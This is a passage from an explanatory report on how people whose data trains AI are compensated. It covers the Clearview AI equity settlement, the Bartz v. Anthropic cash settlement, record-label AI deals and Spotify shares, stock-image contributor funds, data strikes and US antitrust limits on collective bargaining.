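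Illinois residents had the strongest claims, and the court noted that equal shares would have been unfair to them. It did not say that ten, five and one were the wrong numbers, but it couldn't tell whether one share was fair compensation for the weaker claims, because nobody had bargained on behalf of the people who held only those claims. It also called the replacement of all eight original representatives a potential "red flag", which the district court will have to look into if there is another settlement.

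The same problem would arise in an equity settlement with authors. Writers who registered their copyrights have much stronger claims in US courts than those who didn't. In 2011 another appeals court threw out a settlement between freelance writers and the owners of electronic databases because the writers with the weakest claims had no representative of their own. If a company offered data contributors a single block of shares, each group with a substantially different claim would need its own representative, and the representatives might take years to agree.

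The case is now back in the district court. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* described the ruling as sending the parties back to the negotiating table. As of September 2026, Public Citizen's case page, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, listed nothing after the July decision. A new deal wouldn't have to resemble the old one. If the parties keep the old terms, they will need new dates, because a revenue period that started with a fresh approval in 2027 and ended that September would cover only a few months. Clearview also faces a jury trial in a separate California lawsuit, due to begin on March 1, 2027, and a loss there could reduce the value of any stake.

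### Schaack's safeguards

The most detailed proposal for handling these settlements is Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025), a student article in the University of Chicago Law Review that the Seventh Circuit cited. Schaack sees real advantages in equity settlements. They make it worthwhile for lawyers to sue start-ups that have no cash, and they can pay more than the company could afford today. The payment also grows with the harm, because each new Clearview customer is another chance for someone to search for a class member's face.

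The last of these is the objectors' complaint from the opposite point of view, and it is true only for the class as a whole. A person the police wrongly arrest after a false match suffers far more than one who never appears in a search, but if both live in Ohio, each gets one share.

Schaack recommends four safeguards:

- *A presumption against approval.* The parties would have to show that the company faces imminent bankruptcy, that the stake is likely to pay more than a bankruptcy would, and that no other kind of settlement would work. Otherwise a company could use its victims as a source of cheap credit, keeping its cash now and paying them later, if at all.
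- *Independent scrutiny of the forecasts.* The court would hire experts in start-up investing and see the company's private accounts. It would also be suspicious of lawyers who wanted their own fees in cash.
- *Protection for the value of the stake.* This includes limits on dilution, alternative ways to get paid, and a settlement master who understands start-ups.
- *Terms that address the moral problem.* The court would withhold approval unless the deal restricted the company's future conduct, and would encourage a way for class members to sell their shares to each other.

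In Schaack's assessment, Clearview probably passes the first two tests, assuming its accounts supported its claims. It fails the other two, so the district court should have sent the parties back to negotiate.

Dilution can greatly reduce the class's payout even if the class is treated the same as the founders. Suppose new investors put $100 million into Clearview for a quarter of the company, and insist on getting their money back first if it is sold. If a buyer then pays only $120 million, the new investors take $100 million and everyone else shares $20 million. The class gets 23% of that, or $4.6 million, whereas 23% of the full sale price would be $27.6 million. The founders' payout shrinks in the same proportion, but unlike the class, they can make up some of the loss through salaries or new grants of shares.

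As one fix, Schaack considers issuing the class extra shares so that it always owns exactly 23%. If investors put $75 million into a company worth $225 million, the company is then worth $300 million, and the class's stake rises from $51.75 million to $69 million although the class has contributed nothing more. Either the other owners lose that $17.25 million, or the new investors demand a lower share price to make up for it. Both outcomes make it harder for the company to raise money, which was the mediator's reason for keeping the stake small. Schaack's milder option, issuing extra shares only when the company sells stock at a lower price than before, avoids most of this problem.

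The first and fourth safeguards are also hard to combine. Courts would allow equity only from companies close to bankruptcy, which are the least able to survive a serious restriction on their business. A court could probably require an opt-out, audits, or a ban on certain customers, but requiring Clearview to stop scraping photographs might put it out of business and make its equity worthless.

### Letting class members sell to each other

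Schaack's internal market would let people who dislike the risk, or who don't want to profit from Clearview, sell their part of the settlement to other class members. Sellers would get some money straight away, while the settlement master kept managing the whole stake. Outsiders couldn't buy at first, because an investor with a large holding might pressure the master, or encourage lawsuits to get cheap stakes in start-ups. In a footnote, the Seventh Circuit called the idea an "intriguing possible solution".

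A market for settlement claims would help people who want cash soon, but the price might be low. Clearview's accounts are confidential, so buyers would have to guess what a claim is worth and would want a discount for the uncertainty. Someone in Ohio with a claim that might be worth $120 in a few years, or nothing, could perhaps sell it for $30, and part of that would go toward running the market.

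People with moral objections could end their financial interest in Clearview by selling, but their faces would still be in the database. Lee objected to the surveillance, which selling her share wouldn't address. She would need a right to have her photographs deleted, which is cheaper to provide than a market for the shares and doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of the company's value.

### The cash settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

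Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay the authors who sued it $1.5 billion in cash for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees and costs. Judge William Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on September 25. Anthropic pays in four instalments, the last due two years after that date.

Anthropic paid for pirating the books, not for training on them, so the settlement doesn't set a price for training data. An author whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned got nothing. The owners of most of the roughly seven million pirated files also got nothing, because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books with a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. For most trade books, author and publisher split the money equally by default, which leaves an author about $1,500 before fees.

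Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded as much as $72 billion. Unlike Clearview, Anthropic could easily pay a large sum, as it had announced a $13 billion investment round the week of the settlement.

Besides paying the authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated copies. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and kept the right to sue over what Anthropic's models produce. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to retrain any model, nor did it give Anthropic a licence for future training. These concessions are modest, but the Clearview class got no comparable ones, even though Clearview could delete a face more easily than Anthropic could remove a book from a model.

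### If the authors had taken shares

Suppose, hypothetically, that the authors had taken the same $1.5 billion in Anthropic shares. The September 2025 investment round valued the company at $183 billion, so they would have owned about 0.82% of it. Their stake at a later date would be worth:

value of shares = $1.5 billion × (new valuation ÷ $183 billion) × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the fraction of their original percentage lost to dilution. The table assumes 20%, which would reduce 0.82% to 0.66%. The 20% is a plausible guess. Investors paid nearly $120 billion in and alongside the November 2026 listing, which would alone have caused about 8% dilution if all of it bought new shares. Anthropic had also raised money and paid staff in shares before then.

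| Share price in November 2026 | Approximate valuation | Stake without dilution | Stake with 20% dilution | Per book with 20% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | $12.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $20,000 |
| $88.91 (close on the second day) | $1.6 trillion | $13.1 billion | $10.5 billion | $21,000 |
| $111.50 (opening price) | $2.0 trillion | $16.4 billion | $13.1 billion | $26,000 |

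At the second day's closing price, the authors would have had about seven times as much as they got in cash. Even with 40% dilution, they would have had more than five times as much.

The authors might not have been able to collect it. Companies usually bar existing shareholders from selling for several months after a listing, so they might still have been holding their shares while the price moved. They could have sold few or no shares before the listing, and an author who needed $3,000 in 2025 would have had to wait more than a year.

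The authors would also have borne the risk that Anthropic did badly. With 20% dilution, the shares would have been worth less than the cash if the company had been valued at under $229 billion when the authors sold them. If the company had fallen to a tenth of its 2025 value, the shares would have been worth about $240 per book. Investors in private companies often get special rights, such as being repaid first in a sale, so authors with ordinary shares could have lost everything while those investors recovered some of their money.

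In September 2025, $1.5 billion in shares was worth about the same as $1.5 billion in cash, by the best estimate of people investing their own money. The shares then rose enormously in value, but the authors' lawyers were not careless to forgo that gain. They were choosing for the owners of half a million books, many of whom had no savings to risk, and had good reason to prefer a certain payment.

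Anthropic would have had its own reason to prefer cash, since paying in shares would have cost its other owners about $10 billion by November 2026. A company that expects to grow quickly doesn't want to hand out its stock at today's price. Clearview offered equity because it had no choice. Companies that offer plaintiffs shares will therefore tend to be those that are short of money or doubt their own prospects, and only rarely those growing as fast as Anthropic. Schaack's presumption would reinforce this pattern. A court that followed it would have rejected an all-share deal in *Bartz* because Anthropic could pay cash.

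A settlement could instead let each author choose between cash and shares. Anthropic would have needed an arrangement like Clearview's settlement master to hold the shares, because US law generally requires a private company to publish regular financial reports once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet certain tests of wealth or financial expertise. But authors who believed in the company could have knowingly taken the risk of holding shares, while the rest took a guaranteed $3,000. Clearview couldn't offer its class that choice because it didn't have the cash.

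## Shares and royalties negotiated by record labels and publishers

Authors and the people in Clearview's database needed class actions because few had a claim large enough to pursue alone. A company that owns thousands of works can negotiate directly with an AI developer, and most of the money and shares agreed so far have gone to such companies. How much reaches the works' creators (the pass-through) depends on contracts that many of them signed before generative AI existed.

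### The music deals

In 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs from written prompts. Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025, for a payment and a licence covering its recordings and songs (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). Warner settled with both start-ups in November. Universal and Sony continued their lawsuits against Suno (TheWrap, *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*), and Sony's cases against both start-ups were still open in June 2026 (Tech Times, *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026).

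| Deal | What the rights holder gets | Lawsuit ended | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Settlement payment and licence income | Universal's | Agreed; new service planned for 2026 |
| Warner and Udio, November 2025 | Licence income | Warner's | Agreed; new service planned for 2026 |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | Share of revenue | Warner's | Licensed models released September 2026 |
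| All three majors and Klay, by November 2025 | Licence income | None | Agreed; Klay's service still to come in September 2026 |
| All three majors and Stability AI, August 2026 | Shares, bought in a funding round | None | Investment announced |
| BMG, Believe and Suno, September 2026 | Share of revenue | None | Music being added to Suno's models |
| Universal and ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Licence income | None | Platform launched |

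Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained its new models on licensed Warner music and its own users' data, and will retire the older models. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the agreements share revenue with rights holders but wouldn't disclose the terms. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reports that Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers. He did not say how much they would get.

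In the clearest case of labels taking equity, Universal, Warner and Sony Music joined a $76 million funding round for Stability AI alongside ordinary investors. The company disclosed no valuation, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*. Universal and Warner had already signed partnerships with Stability AI. Without a valuation, their artists can't tell whether the labels paid full value for the shares or got a discount because of the music they control.

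### Film studios and news publishers

The best-known film deal has collapsed. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora, OpenAI's video generator, use more than 200 of its characters for three years. Disney also said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and it was to receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026. The deal was never final and no money changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

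Even if the warrants had become valuable, the animators who drew the characters would have had little claim on them. Under US copyright law, an employer is normally the legal author of what its employees create. The same rule applies to most newspaper reporters.

News publishers have mostly taken cash. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI, signed in May 2024, was reportedly worth more than $250 million, though part of that was credit for using OpenAI's products, which is hard to divide among reporters. The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, while continuing to sue OpenAI. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity offered publishers a revenue share instead. It set aside $42.5 million and promised them 80% of the income from a new subscription, and like the other two deals, this one did not end a lawsuit.

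French journalists have a better legal position than American ones. EU law gives press publishers a special right to their articles, and it entitles the journalists who wrote them to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online services under that right. Le Monde has said that it gives its journalists a quarter of its AI licensing income. American newspapers can share this income voluntarily, but US copyright law doesn't require them to.

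### How the labels got their Spotify shares

Record labels received equity in the streaming service Spotify in exchange for other people's work. In 2008 Spotify needed the labels' music to launch, and it issued 18% of its shares to the four major labels of the time and Merlin, an agency for independent labels. Together they paid €8,804.40 for the shares, according to company records described in Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought*.

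The full price was higher than that. Hypebot's *Sony Sells $750M Spotify Stock, Will Artists Get Fair Share?* explains that the labels took stock in place of some early royalties and advances. Artists would have been due part of those royalties, so they had a good claim to part of the shares.

Later investment diluted the labels' stakes in Spotify. Warner's fell from 4% to about 1.9% by the time Spotify listed in 2018. Sony's fell only from 6% to 5.7%, apparently because it bought more shares with its own money.

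| Label | What it sold | Proceeds | Artists' part | Did unpaid advances reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Half its stake, 2018 | $768 million | Perhaps 32.5%, or $250 million | No |
| Warner | Its whole stake, 2018 | $504 million | 25%, or $126 million | Yes |
| Universal | Nearly a sixth of its stake, first half of 2026 | $467 million | An estimated 28%, or $131 million | No |
| Merlin | Its whole stake, 2018 | Probably over $100 million | Paid to member labels | Depended on each label |

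Most of these figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026). Music Business Worldwide estimated the 28% from a takeover bidder's numbers because Universal hasn't stated a proportion or a payment date. Sony's percentage comes from Celebrity Net Worth, which is a weak source for this figure.

### What artists received

Sony and Warner each divided the money with a version of this formula:

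artist's payment = sale proceeds × artist's part of the label's revenue × artist's royalty rate

Warner calculated what percentage of its Spotify revenue came from each track. Sony calculated each artist's percentage of its Spotify revenue and of its total revenue, then averaged the two, which helped artists who had sold CDs and downloads in Spotify's early years. Music Business Worldwide gives the example of an artist who brought in 0.33% of Sony's Spotify revenue and 0.5% of its total revenue. If Sony divided up $750 million, that artist's work would account for about $3.1 million. At a royalty rate of 16%, the artist would receive $498,000 of that and Sony would keep the rest.

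How much of the money a label passes on to an artist depends mostly on the artist's royalty rate. Warner's 25% was roughly the average rate in its artists' contracts, weighted by how much each artist earned on Spotify. An artist with an old, low-rate contract got less per stream than a newer artist with a higher rate, although Spotify had needed both artists' recordings.

Advances matter almost as much. A label usually pays an artist an advance, then keeps the artist's royalties until it has recouped that sum. Suppose an artist still owes $30,000 and is due $10,000 from the Spotify sale. Sony would pay the $10,000 in cash, while Warner would subtract it from the debt, leaving $20,000. A Warner artist who never earned enough to clear the balance would therefore never receive any of the money. According to Music Week's *Warner Music Group letter reveals Spotify windfall terms for artists*,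 Warner's method favoured a minority of successful artists. The $126 million in the table is what Warner credited to accounts, and artists probably received much less in cash.

Sony said its calculation covered nearly 100,000 artists. If the $250 million figure is right, the average payment was at most about $2,500, and most artists would have received much less because the formula was based on revenue. Independent labels that had left Sony's distribution business before Spotify's listing apparently got nothing.

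Universal's better terms were due in large part to Taylor Swift. When she signed with the company in 2018, she made it a condition that Universal would share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with all its artists, without deducting their unpaid advances. Few musicians could have demanded that, and the others benefited only because she asked for it on their behalf.

Artists also had no say in when the labels sold. Warner sold its first large batch of Spotify shares in 2018, when they were trading between $144 and $170. Universal waited until 2026 and got about $430 a share. The delay happened to benefit Universal's artists, though some had been waiting since 2008. Universal sold to fund purchases of its own stock, as it tried to raise its share price (TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026)).

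### How much of an AI licence reaches the makers

The size of the AI payments is still secret, but it can be roughly estimated from Spotify's figures. Suno's subscriptions were bringing in over $300 million a year by February 2026. Spotify pays about two-thirds of its music revenue to rights holders, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. If Suno did the same, which would be generous, rights holders would get about $200 million a year. If they passed on 25% of that, artists would get $50 million, or $500 each if 100,000 shared it equally.

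The labels would also need a new way to divide what they receive among artists, since a generated song, like a chatbot's answer, doesn't come with a list of the works it drew on. A label could pay each artist in proportion to their share of its ordinary sales, but that would reward popularity rather than usefulness to the model.

A royalty formula also excludes people who receive no royalties, such as session violinists, who typically earn a fee for the recording date and own no part of the record. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had broken a collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them (Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). The dispute was still going in September, when *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing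 Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) identified the AI companies as Suno and Udio.

In late 2024 HarperCollins let authors of certain nonfiction titles choose whether to accept a three-year AI licence worth $5,000 per book, half of which would go to the author. Taylor & Francis sold AI companies access to its catalogue without first asking its academic authors. It said it would pay royalties according to their contracts, so an academic who had signed away the copyright for no royalty might be owed nothing.

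### Funds run by stock-image agencies

Stock-image agencies have gone further than most publishers in setting up ways to pay contributors. Shutterstock, which licenses pictures to OpenAI and other developers, announced a Contributor Fund in October 2022. The company pays photographers according to how much of their work is in the datasets it licenses, and lets them opt out of future datasets.

The payments are tiny. Photographers who compared their first payouts reported less than one cent per image, so someone with 5,000 images would have received under $50. Shutterstock said it earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, but it has hundreds of millions of images, so even a large fraction of that income would be well under a dollar per image.

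Adobe paid a bonus in September 2023 to people whose pictures it had used to train Firefly, its image generator. The amount depended on how many images they had in Adobe's library and how often customers had licensed them over a year. Adobe didn't publish an average, and contributors couldn't opt out of the training. Getty Images shares revenue from its own generator with contributors, based partly on their number of files and partly on what they earn from ordinary licences. In October 2025 it licensed its pictures to Perplexity for display in search results.

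All three agencies pay photographers in cash rather than shares. The payments supplement photographers' usual licensing income, but a cent per image won't make up for the income they lose if customers start generating pictures instead of licensing them.

### Reddit's offer to its users

Reddit is a rare case of a platform offering shares to the people who wrote its content. When it went public in March 2024, it reserved 8% of the offering, about 1.76 million shares, mainly for active users and volunteer moderators in the US. They could buy at the offer price of $34 and sell immediately. The shares closed at $50.44 on the first day.

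The users had to pay for these shares, so a moderator with no savings would have made nothing. The benefit was access to a price normally offered only to big investors. If the users had bought every reserved share and sold at that day's close, they would have made about $29 million in total, or less than $400 for each of the around 75,000 people Reddit reportedly invited.

Reddit had meanwhile signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The share offer didn't give users a portion of that money or a say over which developers could buy their posts. It rewarded some of the people who had contributed most, but taking part depended on their activity on the site and their ability to pay, not on whether their posts had trained a model.

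### What the labels won and what they may have traded away

The argument for the labels is that they have won changes from AI companies that no individual songwriter could have. In *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, an opinion piece in Music Business Worldwide, Ed Newton-Rex argues that the Udio deal disproved the AI industry's claim that paying for training was unrealistic. Newton-Rex runs a nonprofit that certifies AI models trained on licensed data. Udio also agreed to keep generated songs on its own platform, so they can't flood streaming services. Suno is replacing its models, a change the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not get in their $1.5 billion settlement.

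Suno's new models may retain some of the benefit of the disputed training, since Brody said they incorporate "technical and preference learnings" from the earlier ones. The labels have also continued to sue AI companies. Warner and Sony sued Anthropic in August 2026, the same month they invested in Stability AI.

Critics worry that a label will accept shares instead of royalties that it would have to split with its artists. Suppose a developer offers a label either $100 in royalties or some of its shares, and the artists' contracts entitle them to 25% of royalties but nothing from shares. The label would keep $75 of the royalties, so it gains by taking shares worth more than that. If it takes $80 in shares, the label is $5 better off, the developer saves $20, and the artists lose $25.

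Fortune (2015) suggested that the labels' ownership of Spotify shares might encourage self-dealing. The evidence at the time was unproven allegations, including a claim that Sony had accepted advertising on Spotify instead of charging market rates for some music. A promise to share equity on the same terms as royalties removes that incentive. But Warner announced its policy in February 2016, more than seven years after it received the shares, and described it as covering "streaming services", a category that doesn't include Stability AI.

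I think the labels' bargaining has helped musicians as a group, mainly by establishing that developers should pay for training and by limiting what they can do with the results. There is much less evidence that musicians have received money from it. The labels are in the best position to provide that evidence, but they have kept the terms private.

After Universal's settlement with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit for music creators, called for consent, fair compensation and clarity about the deals, according to Complete Music Update (2025). It asked what percentage artists would get, and whether labels would count settlement money against unpaid advances (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*). It also asked what happens when two writers of the same song disagree about training. Universal says artists will opt in to the new platform,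 but that doesn't resolve a disagreement between co-writers.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says a standard publishing contract doesn't give the publisher AI training rights, so the publisher has to ask for them. It considers HarperCollins's equal split too generous to the publisher, because the publisher does little more in such a deal than an agent would. Literary agents usually take 15%, which would have left an author with $4,250 of the $5,000 instead of $2,500.

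## Collective bargaining over training data

Universal and HarperCollins could negotiate with AI developers because each controls thousands of works. Freelance journalists and independent musicians each have too little to sell for a developer to care about a refusal. They can get developers to negotiate only by joining a large group whose members agree not to sell separately. Such a group can bargain over how developers use its data as well as the price.

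### Where a group's power comes from

A group has power over a developer only if the developer would be worse off without the group's data. The most a developer will pay is the smaller of two amounts:

highest payment = the lower of (value lost without the data, cost of the best substitute)

This is why the owners of the two near-duplicate encyclopedias in the earlier example could demand up to 6 together but nothing separately, since a buyer refused by one owner could turn to the other.

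Power grows faster than membership. If a group withholds a random fraction *f* of the training data, the scaling laws described earlier imply that:

rise in the model's error = (1 − f)^(−β) − 1

The table uses the earlier image-recognition figure of 0.082 for β.

| Data withheld | Rise in error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 46% |

A group that withheld 30% of the training data could barely hurt the developer, while a nearly complete strike would do serious damage. A small group can still have a lot of power if its data is unusual. Radiologists who held every labelled scan of a rare disease could stop a company from building software to detect it, even if the scans were a tiny part of all medical images.

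### What weakens it

The biggest problem for authors is that developers already have copies of their books. Suppose a group of newspapers supplies an archive and new articles worth a combined $100 million a year to a developer. If the developer has already copied the archive and can lawfully keep it, the group can withhold only new articles, which might be worth $40 million a year. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for this kind of collective action, similarly says that a strike's effect depends on whether regulators can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

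Substitutes lower the maximum price further. If a news agency would sell the developer most of the same facts for $15 million, the newspapers can't get more than that. Developers also train on substitutes that require no new human work, such as synthetic data (text that another model wrote) and maths and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Synthetic data can't provide the results of yesterday's election, but it can replace a lot of ordinary prose. Better training methods also let a model learn more from the same text, which reduces the loss from having less of it.

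Members of the group may also defect. If ten newspapers split the $15 million equally, each would get $1.5 million. A newspaper whose coverage overlaps heavily with the others' might instead sell alone for $4 million, saving the developer $11 million and leaving the other nine with almost nothing to bargain with. As the table above shows, if a group withholds 99% of the data and members with 9% of it sell, the damage to the model falls by more than half.

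To withhold their data, contributors also need control over the copies. In May 2024 some users of the programming site Stack Overflow tried to delete or deface their answers after the site agreed to supply data to OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

A group therefore has the most bargaining power when it supplies new material that developers need repeatedly, such as current news. A chatbot that searches the web needs today's articles, no matter how many old ones its developer has copied.

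### The simulated data strikes of 2019

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data but may keep using the service. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested the idea on film recommendation software. They used two sets of ratings from the website MovieLens, one with 1 million ratings by 6,040 users and one with 20 million. For each simulated strike, they chose strikers at random, removed all their ratings and trained the recommender on what was left. They tried 16 strike sizes, from 0.01% of users to 99%, and repeated each 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger.

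The measure of success was the share of films rated four stars or more by a user that the recommender placed near the top of that user's list. With all the data in the smaller dataset, this share was 77.4%. A strike by 30% of users cut it to 76.7%. A boycott, in which the same people also stopped using the site, cut it to 53.9%.

The full system does only 1.4 percentage points better than a list that ranks films by average rating, so the strike's seemingly small effect amounts to half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method from 1999.

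The larger dataset was harder to damage:

| Benefit of personalisation lost in a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, most of the loss fell on the strikers themselves, who got generic lists because the site no longer had data on their tastes. There, 77% of users would have had to join the strike to hurt other users as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset.

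A strike by a distinctive group could hurt similar people more than others. When half of the women struck, results for the other women worsened about four times as much as results for men. For horror fans, the ratio was seven. Organisers could use this to drive a particular audience to a competitor, but it also means that strikers mostly hurt the people they are trying to help.

The 30% figure came from surveys in which roughly that share of consumers had bought or avoided a product for political reasons. At Netflix, 30% would have been about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?* Avoiding a brand is also easier than finding and deleting years of data.

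These results probably overstate what a strike could do to a language model. A recommender needs each user's history to serve that user, but a novelist who withholds a book gets the same chatbot as everyone else. The 4.2% is a better guide than the 37%, and even that is probably too high, because language models train on far more data than 20 million film ratings. The simulation also assumed that the company would delete the strikers' old data and retrain without it, which developers of large models rarely do.

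The closest equivalent today may be a strike by chatbot users. Developers train their models on users' conversations and ratings of answers, and several let users opt out in the settings. If millions of people opted out at once, a developer would lose fresh data that it can't easily scrape elsewhere.

### The case for bargaining, and whether it improves oversight

The case for collective bargaining in a 2025 paper by Vincent and colleagues goes beyond higher pay for writers. As AI makes public information easier to exploit, they expect the gains to go to the companies with the most capital to act on it. Those companies can then buy up more of the economy until, in the extreme case, a few of them control nearly everything, which the paper calls a "capital singularity". Publishing all data openly would not prevent this, because the richest companies would still gain the most from it.

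They propose instead that trusted representatives hold the data of large groups and license it selectively. They want regulators to declare such groups lawful, and researchers to build tools for tracking data and estimating its value. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders.

Large licence fees could work against this aim by keeping small developers out of the market. To avoid this, the paper suggests letting everyone except the market leaders use some data freely. It also concedes in a footnote that contributors could form a harmful "labor cartel" of their own.

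Such a group might negotiate money terms, which cover fees, royalties and shares, and conduct terms, which set whether the developer needs consent, what it must disclose, who may audit it and which uses are off limits. A developer can treat a fee as a cost of doing business and otherwise carry on as before, but a ban on cloning members' voices applies no matter how profitable the cloning would be.

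Vincent and colleagues claim that bargaining would also improve oversight. They argue that developers that work with data groups would understand their systems in more detail and predict harms better, and that regular contact between the two sides would create some accountability. They do not test these claims.

The claim is partly plausible, because a developer that has to pay for data needs to record where it came from, and those records help when someone finds that a source contained private medical notes or instructions for making weapons. But a list of sources reveals little about how a finished model will behave. Later training that has nothing to do with the novels or news articles in the original data can teach a model to deceive its users.

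The groups would also need a way to check what developers tell them. Wührl and colleagues argue that creators' current protests are fundamentally about non-disclosure, since people can't exercise their rights over data if they don't know who used it. A contractual ban on a particular use does little if nobody outside the company can detect a breach, so disclosure and audit terms have to come before most others.

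Members may not want to pay for those terms. Suppose a developer offers a group of 1,000 photographers $120 million without audits or $100 million with them. Insisting on audits would cost each photographer $20,000, while most of the benefit would go to the public. A group might still insist on audits to protect its own royalties, but those audits would check how much the developer used its pictures rather than whether the model was safe.

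A better argument in the paper is that groups can use data they never sell to test AI models. A proper test requires questions that the model hasn't seen in training. A medical association with unpublished cases could use them to check a diagnostic system independently of its developer. This would improve oversight, but it depends on keeping the data private and wouldn't require any bargaining.

### Why US law deters independent sellers

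Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. The ban applies to two freelance illustrators who agree on a minimum fee much as it applies to two oil companies. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss, and price-fixing can also be a crime.

A sympathetic cause is not a defence to price fixing. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon gave in. But in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, even though their only customer was the government and their pay had been low. A joint refusal by authors to license their books would look similar to the lawyers' refusal to take cases.

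Employees can strike because US antitrust law exempts unions. The exemption doesn't normally cover people who sell licences as independent businesses, as most novelists, photographers and self-employed musicians do. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *Saving the News from Big Tech* that the law makes sense when it stops large companies from fixing prices, but enforces the imbalance of power when it stops publishers from joining together to bargain with tech platforms.

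Joint licensing is possible without an antitrust exemption, but on restrictive terms. ASCAP sells licences to perform millions of songs, under a court settlement with the US government that dates from 1941. It has to license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Songwriters therefore get a common price but can't use ASCAP to withhold their songs collectively.

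### How farmers got an exemption

In a comment on Anthropic's 2021 memo, Andy Jones compared data suppliers to American farmers. Farmers owe part of their bargaining power to a special law, the *Capper-Volstead Act* (1922), which allows them to process and market their products together. Its co-author, Andrew Volstead, argued that business owners could already combine by putting their money into a corporation, while it was "impractical for farmers to combine their farms" in the same way (quoted in Lassen News, *100th anniversary of the Capper-Volstead Act*).

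To qualify for the exemption, the association must operate for its members' benefit and either give each member one vote or pay dividends of no more than 8% a year on members' capital. It also can't handle more produce from outsiders than from members. If it raises prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

The Capper-Volstead Act gives farm cooperatives a limited antitrust exemption, but only if all their members are producers. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that Sunkist, the citrus cooperative, didn't qualify because some of its members were packing companies that grew no fruit. A similar law for data would have to decide whether publishers and record labels count as producers. Including them could let them dominate the group, but excluding them would leave out the rights that many authors have already signed away.

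An exemption would also help authors less than it helped farmers, because a dairy needs new milk every week, while a developer that has copied a novel doesn't need to buy it again.

### The news and music bills

The *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023*, a US Senate bill, would have given news organisations a temporary exemption from antitrust law. Publishers with up to 1,500 full-time employees, and broadcasters, could have formed groups with one vote per member to negotiate with the largest online platforms. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office, which supported the bill, they could have jointly withheld their content during the talks. After six months without a deal, publishers could have demanded "final-offer" arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. An extreme demand is therefore likely to lose.

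The bill covered "crawling" content, so it might have applied to a popular chatbot that displayed or linked to news. But it defined the negotiable terms to exclude any related to the use, display or ranking of content. Publishers could have bargained over the price of access, but apparently not over what a platform did with the articles.

That exclusion addressed the fear that publishers would dictate what platforms showed people, but it didn't satisfy opponents. CDT (2023), a digital rights group, objected that platforms would have to carry and pay for any member's content, however extreme. The bill passed out of committee but died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, according to the tracking site BillTrack50.

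The *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, introduced in the US House of Representatives in May, would let small owners of recordings jointly negotiate with AI companies or jointly refuse to license their music to them. Owners would qualify if they earned less than $1 million from licensing in the previous year or met the official definition of a small business. The bill would allow this only if the talks are "not limited to price".

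The May text has a drafting problem. It exempts negotiations only if they involve nobody except independent music owners and large music platforms. Read literally, that would remove the exemption as soon as the musicians negotiated with an AI company that wasn't also a music platform. Unlike the news bill, the May version also doesn't provide for arbitration or require AI companies to negotiate. The sponsor, Representative Deborah Ross, reintroduced the bill on June 10. Its supporters include the Recording Academy and the musicians' union (Houghton, 2026, *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

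### What the White House framework would change

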